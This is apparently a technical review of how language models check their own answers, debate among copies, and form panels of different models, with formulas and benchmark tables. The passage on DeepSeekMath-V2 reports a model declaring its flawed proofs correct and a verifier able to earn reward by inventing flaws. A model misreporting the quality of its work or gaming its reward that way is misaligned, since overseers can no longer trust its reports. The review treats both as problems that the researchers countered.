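How well a model judges its own answers also depends on the kind of question. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked five small models to judge their own multiple-choice answers with a single word, "True" or "False". On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's self-check scored 0.886 on the same scale, compared with 0.555 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. On TruthfulQA, where many wrong answers are popular misconceptions, the self-check scored only 0.667, compared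 with 0.593 for the average token probability. The self-check of a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.494 on TruthfulQA, no better than guessing. The total probability of the answer's text, which needs no extra call to the model, was often a better guide on TruthfulQA than the self-check.

### Where checking is easier than solving

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Completing a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking a finished one only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes. The obvious way to check a matrix product, by contrast, is to multiply the matrices again. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on Sudoku, logic formulas and school mathematics than on questions that depend on knowledge. But a few lines of code can check a Sudoku grid perfectly, so the tasks best suited to self-checking are often those where an external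 check is also available.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) introduced the generation-verification gap, also known as the solver-verifier gap, which is the improvement in accuracy from keeping only the answers that the model itself rates well. On GSM8K, Qwen-1.5 7B got 53.2% of answers right, and a yes-or-no check with written reasoning added 4.1 percentage points. The 72B version started at 74.6% and gained 3.6 points, while the smallest version gained nothing. For the 14B version, the effect ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 3.2, depending on the method of checking.

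A model can also use this gap to train itself. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, had small models sample several answers per question, discard those they rated poorly, and learn from the most probable of the rest. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on the MATH training questions, without an answer key. In their model of the process, the gap G drives the improvement and shrinks as the solver catches up with the verifier:

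G(t) = G∞ + (G₀ − G∞)e^(−ct)

Here t is training time, G₀ the initial gap, G∞ the final gap and c a positive constant. Progress slows exponentially and levels off, as it did in their experiments. But they measured the gap by the probability the model assigned to its answers, and chose the most probable answer that passed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving common answers more often, as a vote would, rather than from the model's judgment.

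Recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models, which could usually tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the facts. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern with real basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered score 88% of the time.

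Putting s = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.12 into the formula gives an accuracy of 0.87 for accepted answers. That is probably too high for a self-check, because the test used wrong scores that the researchers had made up. GPT-5.4 would presumably be more likely to accept a wrong score it had produced itself.

This difference may also explain why Lu and colleagues found that checking answers to knowledge questions helped little, since their checkers judged answers that models had actually given. Most of those questions were also multiple-choice, so the solver could already recognise the answer instead of recalling it.

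When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an invented question, the models started giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. More reasoning did not close the gap between producing and checking facts in GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

### From self-correction to trained checkers

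*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether models can correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The models of the time struggled to do so, and their answers sometimes got worse after revision.

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly (s = 0.7), and its check accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 80% of wrong ones (f = 0.8). Out of every hundred answers, the check rejects 7 right ones and 6 wrong ones. If the model replaces all 13, accuracy rises only if more than 7 of the replacements are right. If f is 0.3 instead, the check rejects 7 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so accuracy rises if more than 7 of the 28 replacements are right.

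Small models without special training can still fail badly at judging their own answers. Jin and colleagues had one revise its medical answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end and approved by the model. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected.

The biggest change since 2023 is that developers now train models to check answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then had them judge solutions written by a different model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on judging raised its accuracy as a judge from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training on solving raised it only to 46.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter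 model, the two kinds of training gave similar accuracy, 69.5% and 68.8%, so the paper's claim that learning to solve does not improve checking holds mainly for the smaller models.

Learning to judge also improved solving about as much as training on solving did. The largest model averaged 38.4% on six mathematics tests after learning to judge and 38.9% after training on solving, and its solutions were about a quarter as long after learning to judge. The training labels came from an answer key. The training set excluded problems that the model got wrong on every attempt, so it did not cover the errors that resampling cannot reveal.

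In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known attempt to train a model to check its own proofs. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They had trained the verifier by rewarding it for matching the scores that mathematicians gave to proofs. The verifier could earn this reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly but reporting flaws that didn't exist, so they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real.

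They then trained the proof writer with both. About three quarters of its reward depended on the quality of the proof and one quarter on how accurately the model assessed it, so it got more reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it. In the final system, one model wrote 64 proofs per problem, checked each 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, as judged by mathematical experts. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

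The mathematicians' scores gave this checker information that the model's own judgments did not contain. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians. A proof counted as correct if none of many checks found a flaw that review confirmed. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but a proof with a flaw that every check missed would have entered the training data labeled as correct.

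Later systems kept the procedure of writing, checking and revising. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies it with a 30-billion-parameter model. Moshkov and colleagues also built on the procedure, but they dropped the reward for self-assessment and did the checking in separate runs. Their system entered the 2026 Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own checks and the jury of other companies' models had both rated those two proofs higher.

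## Debate among copies of one model

In a self-check, a model sees only its own answer, while in a debate each copy also reads the others' answers and reasoning. Individual copies become more accurate only if they correct mistakes more often than they abandon right answers, and even then, debate isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than a vote.

### Copies that only count answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe a copy's belief about an item as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The copy picks an answer at random, each with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the copy adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer.

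Suppose a copy has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads the answers of two peers with the same belief and adds 1 to the weight of each answer it reads. If both peers are right, its belief rises to 8/12, or 0.67. If one is right, it falls to 7/12, and if neither is, it falls to 6/12. On average, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 of the peers' answers are right, so the copy's expected belief after reading them is (6 + 1.2)/12 = 0.6, the same as before.

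The proof takes one step. Let W be the copy's total weight, p its belief in the right answer and n the number of answers it reads. Its weight on the right answer is pW, and the answers it reads add np to that on average. The expected new belief is

(pW + np)/(W + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. In this model, debate can move a copy towards or away from the right answer on a particular item, but these movements cancel out on average.

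The step from np to p requires the copies giving the answers to have an average belief equal to that of the copy reading them. Copies of one model start with the same belief. If each copy counts every answer, including its own, they all update in the same way and their beliefs stay equal. Choi and colleagues show that the condition can fail partway through a debate if each copy reads only some of the others' answers. Even then, a copy's belief averaged over all possible debates stays at its starting value, because every answer added is right with an average probability of p.

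### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues compared a vote on the first answers of five copies with votes taken after debate, using seven benchmarks of 100 to 300 questions each. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's percentage accuracy when every copy read all the others' answers.

| Benchmark | One answer | Vote, no debate | Two rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
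| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| HH-RLHF (preferred responses) | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

Voting's lead over two rounds of debate comes entirely from the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few questions. Mathematics also suits voting because wrong numerical answers are spread over many different values.

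For Llama 3.1 8B, voting averaged 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for the best form of debate and 62.0% for a single answer. With larger models, voting and debate mostly tied. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best form of debate scored 94.0%. Three copies of GPT-4 scored 87.2% on CommonsenseQA by voting and 87.9% after one round of debate. Debate also takes more computation, since two rounds among five copies require ten additional answers.

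Earlier work had favoured debate, perhaps partly because of how researchers extracted the final answers. When Choi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K using the extraction rule of Du and colleagues, which missed many correct answers, the model appeared to get 66.2% right with one answer, 67.0% with a vote and 75.3% with debate. When they asked each copy to put its final answer in a fixed format, these figures rose to 87.1%, 94.0% and 88.7%, putting the vote ahead of debate.

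To test whether expected accuracy stays constant during debate, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the five copies over five rounds. In most cases it barely changed, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The series starts at round 1, which is the first exchange by the paper's numbering, so it leaves out any change caused by that exchange. On arithmetic, Qwen's accuracy averaged 81.4% when the copies answered separately and 54.0% in round 1. Unless the answers behind the two figures were processed differently, the first exchange lowered accuracy in a way the counting model cannot explain.

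### How agreement weakens the final vote

Answers sampled separately from copies of one model have zero covariance within an item. Once the copies receive each other's answers, their later answers depend on the same earlier ones, and the covariance becomes positive.

If five copies each answer a yes-or-no question independently and are right with probability 0.6, a majority vote over their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. If they then debate and all settle on one of those five answers, picked at random, each copy is still right 60% of the time, as the constant expectation requires. But their unanimous verdict is also right only 60% of the time, because the five votes now amount to one effective vote.

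If all five copies instead switch to whichever answer had the most votes, each copy's accuracy rises from 60% to 68.3%, but the debate returns the same answer as the first vote. Improved accuracy in individual copies is therefore weak evidence for debate unless they become more accurate than the first vote.

Real copies converge much more than they would under the counting rule. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model judge answers from the JudgeBench benchmark. At first the number of copies with the right verdict varied widely from item to item, but by the second round it was usually zero or seven. Under the counting rule, even copies with no initial weights of their own would rarely all agree this soon. After a 4–3 split, each would repeat the majority's verdict with probability 4/7, and all seven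 would agree only about 2% of the time.

The numerical estimates in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study also converged, and the spread within teams of five fell by 93%. Most of the information about which answer the model favours was already in the separate first answers, so this agreement supports the final answer less strongly than it appears to.

Choi and colleagues tried to keep the debate from losing that information. In one version, a copy kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. With these changes, Qwen's average reached at most 76.3%, below the 76.9% from voting without debate. Freezing a copy's answer as soon as it was right raised the average as high as 83.6%, but that requires knowing the correct answers.

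### When one copy has the better argument

The counting model leaves out the reasoning that comes with each answer. In the gem problem, a copy that halved the rubies may read a solution that quotes the last clause and doubles them. One such solution could be more persuasive than two answers of 385 given without reasoning.

Hu and colleagues build this into a different model of debate. Each copy is unsure which interpretation of the task is correct, and treats the others' responses as evidence:

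new belief in an interpretation ∝ prior belief × P(task | interpretation) × the product of P(response | interpretation) over all responses

Suppose the clause has two readings. Someone with the right reading is five times as likely to produce the correct solution as someone with the wrong one, and someone with the wrong reading is twice as likely to produce each of two wrong solutions. Seeing all three solutions multiplies the copy's odds on the right reading by 5/(2 × 2) = 1.25, so it moves towards the right answer even though two of the three solutions are wrong.

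Hu and colleagues prove that debate is more accurate than a vote over the first responses if certain conditions hold. The right interpretation must make the right answer most likely and fit the task best, and no copy can rule it out from the start. At least one first response must fit the right interpretation better than it fits any other interpretation. The responses must also be independent once the interpretation is fixed.

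The last two conditions are the hardest for copies of one model to meet. If four wrong solutions accompany the correct one, the odds of the right reading fall to 5/16 of their previous value, so a single good response doesn't guarantee a correction. Copies also tend to repeat the same mistake, and a copy that treats four repetitions as four independent pieces of evidence will become more confident in the mistake than it should. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that strong shared biases or copying would violate the assumption of independence.

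Their experiments gave mixed results. Seven copies debated for up to ten rounds on six benchmarks, most of them about judging answers. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, tied in one and lost in six. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on every benchmark, with its largest gain, from 77.8% to 81.8%, on LLMBar, which tests judging whether responses follow instructions. The largest change overall was Llama 3.1 8B's drop from 81.8% to 74.0% on a set of reasoning questions. Most of the other differences were smaller than the reported standard errors.

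Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems are compatible. Choi and colleagues describe a symmetrical exchange in which an answer gains influence only through the number of copies that give it. Hu and colleagues assume that a correct response also comes with better evidence. Which theorem applies depends on whether a model can recognise that evidence.

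*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B respond to the content of arguments or only count the answers given. The researchers took correct and incorrect arguments from earlier debates, matched them in length, and removed every mention of an answer. They then measured how each argument changed the odds the model gave to the right answer against a wrong one. The odds were at least seven times as high after the correct argument as after the incorrect one, for both models and both question sets. Since the arguments contained no answers to count, the models were responding to their content.

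In another test, the same models read three short messages supporting the right answer, and their average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5%. This shows how strongly peers can influence a copy, but a copy that believed whatever its peers told it would also improve.

### Misconceptions that all the copies share

A persuasive argument can also be wrong. Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu studied this problem in 2024, using the theory of interpretations that Hu and colleagues later adopted. Choi and colleagues summarise the 2024 findings as showing that debates often converge on the majority opinion even when it reflects a common misconception. If most copies start from the same false belief, each reads several fluent arguments for it in the others' responses.

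Debate between judges can also increase their biases. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), biases in the judges' verdicts grew significantly between their separate judgments and the first round of debate. The biases showed little sign of shrinking in later rounds, and the scores stabilized as the judges came to agree.

When copies of a model share a misconception, voting does not correct it, and debate can lead the occasional copy with the right answer to switch to the wrong one. A correct copy helps only if its reasons convince the others before it changes its answer to match theirs.

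### Confidence that tracks correctness

Copies might also count some answers more heavily than others. The earlier copy had weights of 6 and 4 and two peers. If each right answer from a peer adds 1.5 to the matching weight and each wrong answer adds 0.5, the copy's expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.637 in one round. If the two increments are swapped, it falls to 0.563.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that if each copy weights answers by their stated confidence, and confident answers are more likely to be right, the expected belief in the right answer rises over the debate.

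Weighting answers by confidence helps only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. If confidence is just higher on easy questions, all the answers to a question gain the same weight and the balance between them doesn't change. Bahuguna's measurements on GPQA are discouraging, since confidence in the answer letter was the same for right and wrong samples of the same question.

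Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train models to report their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use the other copies' reports. The rewards depended on an answer key. They then tested five copies on questions from GPQA and ARC-Challenge, two benchmarks left out of the training.

| Model and test | Vote | Ordinary debate | Trained debate with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 33.5% | 33.9% | 35.0% |
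| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 88.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 83.2% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

The vote used the untrained models, so the table does not isolate the effect of sharing confidence. A closer comparison used copies trained to pick right answers but not rewarded for confidence. These copies scored 35.3% and 35.0% on GPQA, against 36.1% and 35.2% with confidence, when both versions began with more varied answers. Much of the improvement could therefore come from training on an answer key rather than from the reports of confidence.

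In Yoa and colleagues' system, one copy of the model answers alone and debates with other copies only if the token probabilities in its answer suggest that it is uncertain. The system used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single answer. It cannot catch the first copy's confident mistakes, because no other copy checks them.

### The supply of right answers

Before a copy can persuade the others, it has to produce the right answer. Zhao and colleagues call the share of items on which some first answer is right but the vote is wrong the recoverable headroom. It equals coverage minus the accuracy of the vote. They divide the gain from debate over the first vote into three parts:

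gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the recoverable headroom, and R is the share of it that debate recovers. N is the share of items on which no first answer is right, and I is the share of those that debate gets right. V is the accuracy of the first vote, and L is the share of the vote's right answers that debate turns wrong. The equation follows from these definitions, so it holds for any debate, and it shows what debate must do to beat the first vote.

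In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues made versions of Qwen3-4B by adding small random changes to its weights, then chose four whose answers complemented each other. The four versions debated 300 questions. Their first vote was right on 72.3% of the questions and coverage was 84.0%, leaving headroom of 11.7 percentage points. Five rounds of debate raised accuracy to 76.3%.

Coverage meanwhile fell to 76.3%, the same as the accuracy of the majority vote, so on every question where any copy still had the right answer, the majority had it too. During the debate, the majority had adopted some correct minority answers, but the copies had abandoned others.

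Ordinary copies also did better with debate than with voting in this study. At a similar budget, debate among four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% accuracy over eight groups of questions, against 71.6% for a vote over 20 samples. For OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of Qwen's advantage came from one group of 60 questions on morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Over the other seven groups, debate gained less than one percentage point on average.

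When Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds, choosing complementary versions of the models made debate 1.0 to 2.0 points more accurate than ordinary debate. They also tested whether the models needed to exchange answers. Accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.5% when a model judged the first answers immediately, but reached 78.3% to 78.5% when it judged after two or three rounds. Reading and revising therefore added about two points.

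A simpler way to increase the supply is to draw more samples and start the debate with ones that differ from each other. Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers and chose five with as many distinct values as possible. This raised coverage from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, debates that started this way were still less accurate than a plain vote, by 2.1 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama.

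Choosing distinct answers discards information about how often the model gave each one. Suppose seven of ten samples of the gem problem give 595 and the others give 560, 225 and 385. The chosen five contain all three wrong answers and two copies of the right one, so the right answer's share falls from 70% to 40%. Zhu and colleagues prove that varied starts help if debates with more distinct answers are at least as likely to succeed, but that assumption is in doubt. In ordinary debates, the correlation between initial variety and the gain from debating was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

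Debates between different models can also end with the right answer outvoted. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different developers debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. They ended in a 2–1 split on 39.1% of the questions, and the lone model was right in 25.5% of those splits. Always following the lone model would have been a mistake, and another language model that read the debates and chose a side did worse than the majority vote.

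A small conventional classifier did better, using signs such as whether the lone model had kept its position and offered new arguments. Of the cases where it overruled the majority and changed whether the answer was right, 81.2% were corrections. He and colleagues trained it on labelled debates and tuned its threshold to maximise the gain on each benchmark, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

### Different evidence, and models that stop gaining

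Copies of a model that answer the same question from the same text can exchange little beyond their reasoning. If they can look things up, one copy may find a document that another has not seen. Its report then gives the other copy evidence that sampling that copy again would not supply.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks that take many steps and involve tools such as web search. The models worked alone and in four kinds of team, with a matched computing budget. In one kind of team, the copies debated until they reached consensus. The table shows the average success rate of these debating teams on four benchmarks.

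| Task | One agent | Debate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | 60.9% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | −41.5% |

Financial research divides into parts, such as company filings and news, that several agents can investigate at once, while crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps that depend on one another. Teams spent part of their budget discussing steps that a single agent just carried out, so their worse results in Minecraft need not come from correlated errors.

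Across the six benchmarks in the study, teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A capable agent leaves fewer failures to correct, but the overhead of coordination remains. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the published version of the study, Kim, Gu and colleagues report that this threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of the configurations on two benchmarks of programming and command-line tasks. They present it as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. It did not hold for the office tasks, where debate helped even though a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time.

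The study also cannot show whether debate beats voting. The teams that did not communicate joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the experiment had no condition comparable to self-consistency.

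## Panels of different models

A panel of different models can cancel one model's bias on an item if the other models err differently, whereas taking more samples from that model cannot. But a second model may be less accurate than the first, so whether adding it helps depends on how large its errors are and how strongly they correlate with the first model's.

### When a less accurate model improves an average

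Suppose one averages two models' numerical estimates with equal weight. Let e₁ and e₂ be their errors, and measure the size of each model's errors by the square root of its average squared error over a set of items. Take the first model's error size as the unit, so that it equals 1, and let x be the second model's. Let r be the average of the product e₁e₂, divided by x. If neither model has an overall bias, r is the ordinary correlation of their errors over items. The squared error of the combined estimate is then, on average,

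E[((e₁ + e₂)/2)²] = (1 + x² + 2rx)/4

The first model alone has an average squared error of 1, so adding the second helps if

x² + 2rx < 3, which is the same as x < √(r² + 3) − r

| Correlation r | How much larger the second model's error may be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 1 | 0% |

If we know x, the ratio of the second model's error to the first's, and r, the correlation between their errors, we can give the weaker model less weight. Including the second model with a small weight reduces the combined error whenever rx is below 1. At r = 0.8, for example, it helps as long as the second model's error is less than 25% larger than the first's. But estimating x and r requires an answer key.

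*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports figures that can be used to test the condition. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors across the questions averaged 0.77 across pairs of models.

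Claude was the most accurate, with an average squared error of 0.161, against 0.182 for Gemini and 0.183 for GPT-4o. In root-mean-square terms, Gemini's error was 6% larger than Claude's and GPT-4o's was 7% larger. After allowing for the models' overall biases, r is about 0.75 between Claude and Gemini and 0.83 between Claude and GPT-4o. The condition therefore permits an error up to 14% larger for Gemini and 9% larger for GPT-4o, and both models meet it. Averaging Claude with Gemini would lower the squared error to about 0.150, and averaging it with GPT-4o would lower it to 0.157. Averaging all three would also give about 0.150, so adding GPT-4o to the Claude-Gemini average doesn't improve it. The site's human forecasters had an average squared error of 0.084.

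All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 0.07 to 0.14 on average. Averaging their estimates leaves a bias of 0.11 because they all err in the same direction.

The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks for Spiro's conclusion that the three models amount to a single source with some noise. Every forecaster's error includes the same unpredictable outcome. If two programs output independent random probabilities around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The condition for a weaker member still applies, because it concerns the whole error, including the part that nobody could have predicted.

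### Three measures of similar mistakes

For questions with fixed options, researchers measure the similarity of two models' mistakes in several ways, and the resulting numbers are not interchangeable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option, using only the questions that both get wrong. Error correlation uses all the questions and scores each answer 1 if wrong and 0 if right, so it shows whether two models tend to fail on the same questions, but not whether they choose the same wrong option.

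Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two kinds of information in a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, right or wrong, averaged over questions. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if each spread its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. For accuracies a and b and four options, it is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3. Adjusting for chance agreement is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated.

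The table compares three imaginary pairs of models on 100 four-option questions. Every model is right on 80 of them.

| | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Agreement when both wrong | Error correlation | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 10 questions | 6 questions | 60% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Pair B | 10 questions | none | 0% | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Pair C | 4 questions | 4 questions | 100% | 0 | 0.08 |

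The models in pair C always agree when both are wrong, but they fail together no more often than chance would predict. Pairs A and B fail together equally often, but pair A is worse for a vote because its models more often give the same wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models must give the same answer, so the first measure, the rate of agreement when both are wrong, is always 100% and is uninformative.

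### How similar real models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often models make the same mistake. On HELM, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

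More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. In the regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and on about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. A strong model's remaining mistakes may be concentrated on questions that have one very tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

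Similar mistakes also affect panels in which one model judges another's answer. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

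Several 2026 studies compare models within and across families (groups of related models from one developer). *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured error correlation on mathematics and science questions. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) asked 12 models whether proposed answers to medical questions were right. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models accept or reject claims, solutions and programs.

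| | Measure | Same model | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Error correlation | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kohli | Error correlation | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Turkmen and colleagues | Latent correlation | – | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Li and Hai | Latent correlation | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

All these correlations are calculated across items. In the last row, the same-model figure covers true and false claims, while the other two cover only false claims. Using a different model clearly lowers the correlation compared with sampling the same model again. The evidence that the second model should come from another developer is less consistent. Li and Hai found no reliable difference between same-developer and different-developer pairs after controlling for capability and type of task. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different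 companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The latent correlations in the table are higher than the ordinary correlations between models' errors. A latent correlation is the correlation between two models' hidden scores, assuming that the scores are normally distributed and that a model's answer is wrong when its score falls beyond some cutoff. If each model is right half the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.41.

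This assumption also gives a limit for very large panels. If every model is right with probability p, which is above ½, and every pair has a latent correlation ρ, the error of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single model. Turkmen and colleagues derived the same limit for the best possible way of combining the votes when the errors are equally likely whichever answer is correct. A cleverer rule could not get below it by using the votes alone.

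### Nine judges against the best one

Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families on three datasets about how sentences relate to each other. The judges also judged which of two responses was better on the RewardBench benchmark. Each set had 1,000 items.

| | Error correlation over items | Effective votes | Best judge | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
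| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% |

On MNLI, nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. The real panel beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance, and it did worse than its best member on the other three sets. Dropping one judge raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro.

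Changing the prompt or the temperature left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to accurate judges, with weights learned from labelled items, raised accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

The answer keys of the three sentence datasets record majority opinions, which could make the judges' errors look more alike. If the models share a reasonable reading that only a minority of people held, the key marks them all wrong. Kohli found 2.67 effective votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of the people agreed, more than on the full set but far from nine. RewardBench doesn't depend on these majorities, and its result was similar.

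Kohli also tested whether item difficulty explained the correlation. Shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement reduced the correlation to 0.06. But the items people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models, so the test does not rule out difficulty as an explanation.

A more recent panel was tested on questions with a clearer answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written and reviewed by people with legal training. The models' majority vote was correct on 84.3% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was correct on 90.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also did better than the vote.

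When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's failure to these shared mistakes. Weak models also contributed to the failure, because Command R, with an accuracy of 57.7%, had the same weight in the vote as Gemini.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But fifteen random guesses would include the right option 98.7% of the time.

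Panels of more evenly matched models can also gain little. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models, each about 82% accurate, decided how betting questions had turned out. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been about 91% accurate, but it was 82.9% accurate. The models often failed on the same question because the evidence retrieved for it was ambiguous or misleading, which switching models does not fix. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten possible three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

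### The case for panels

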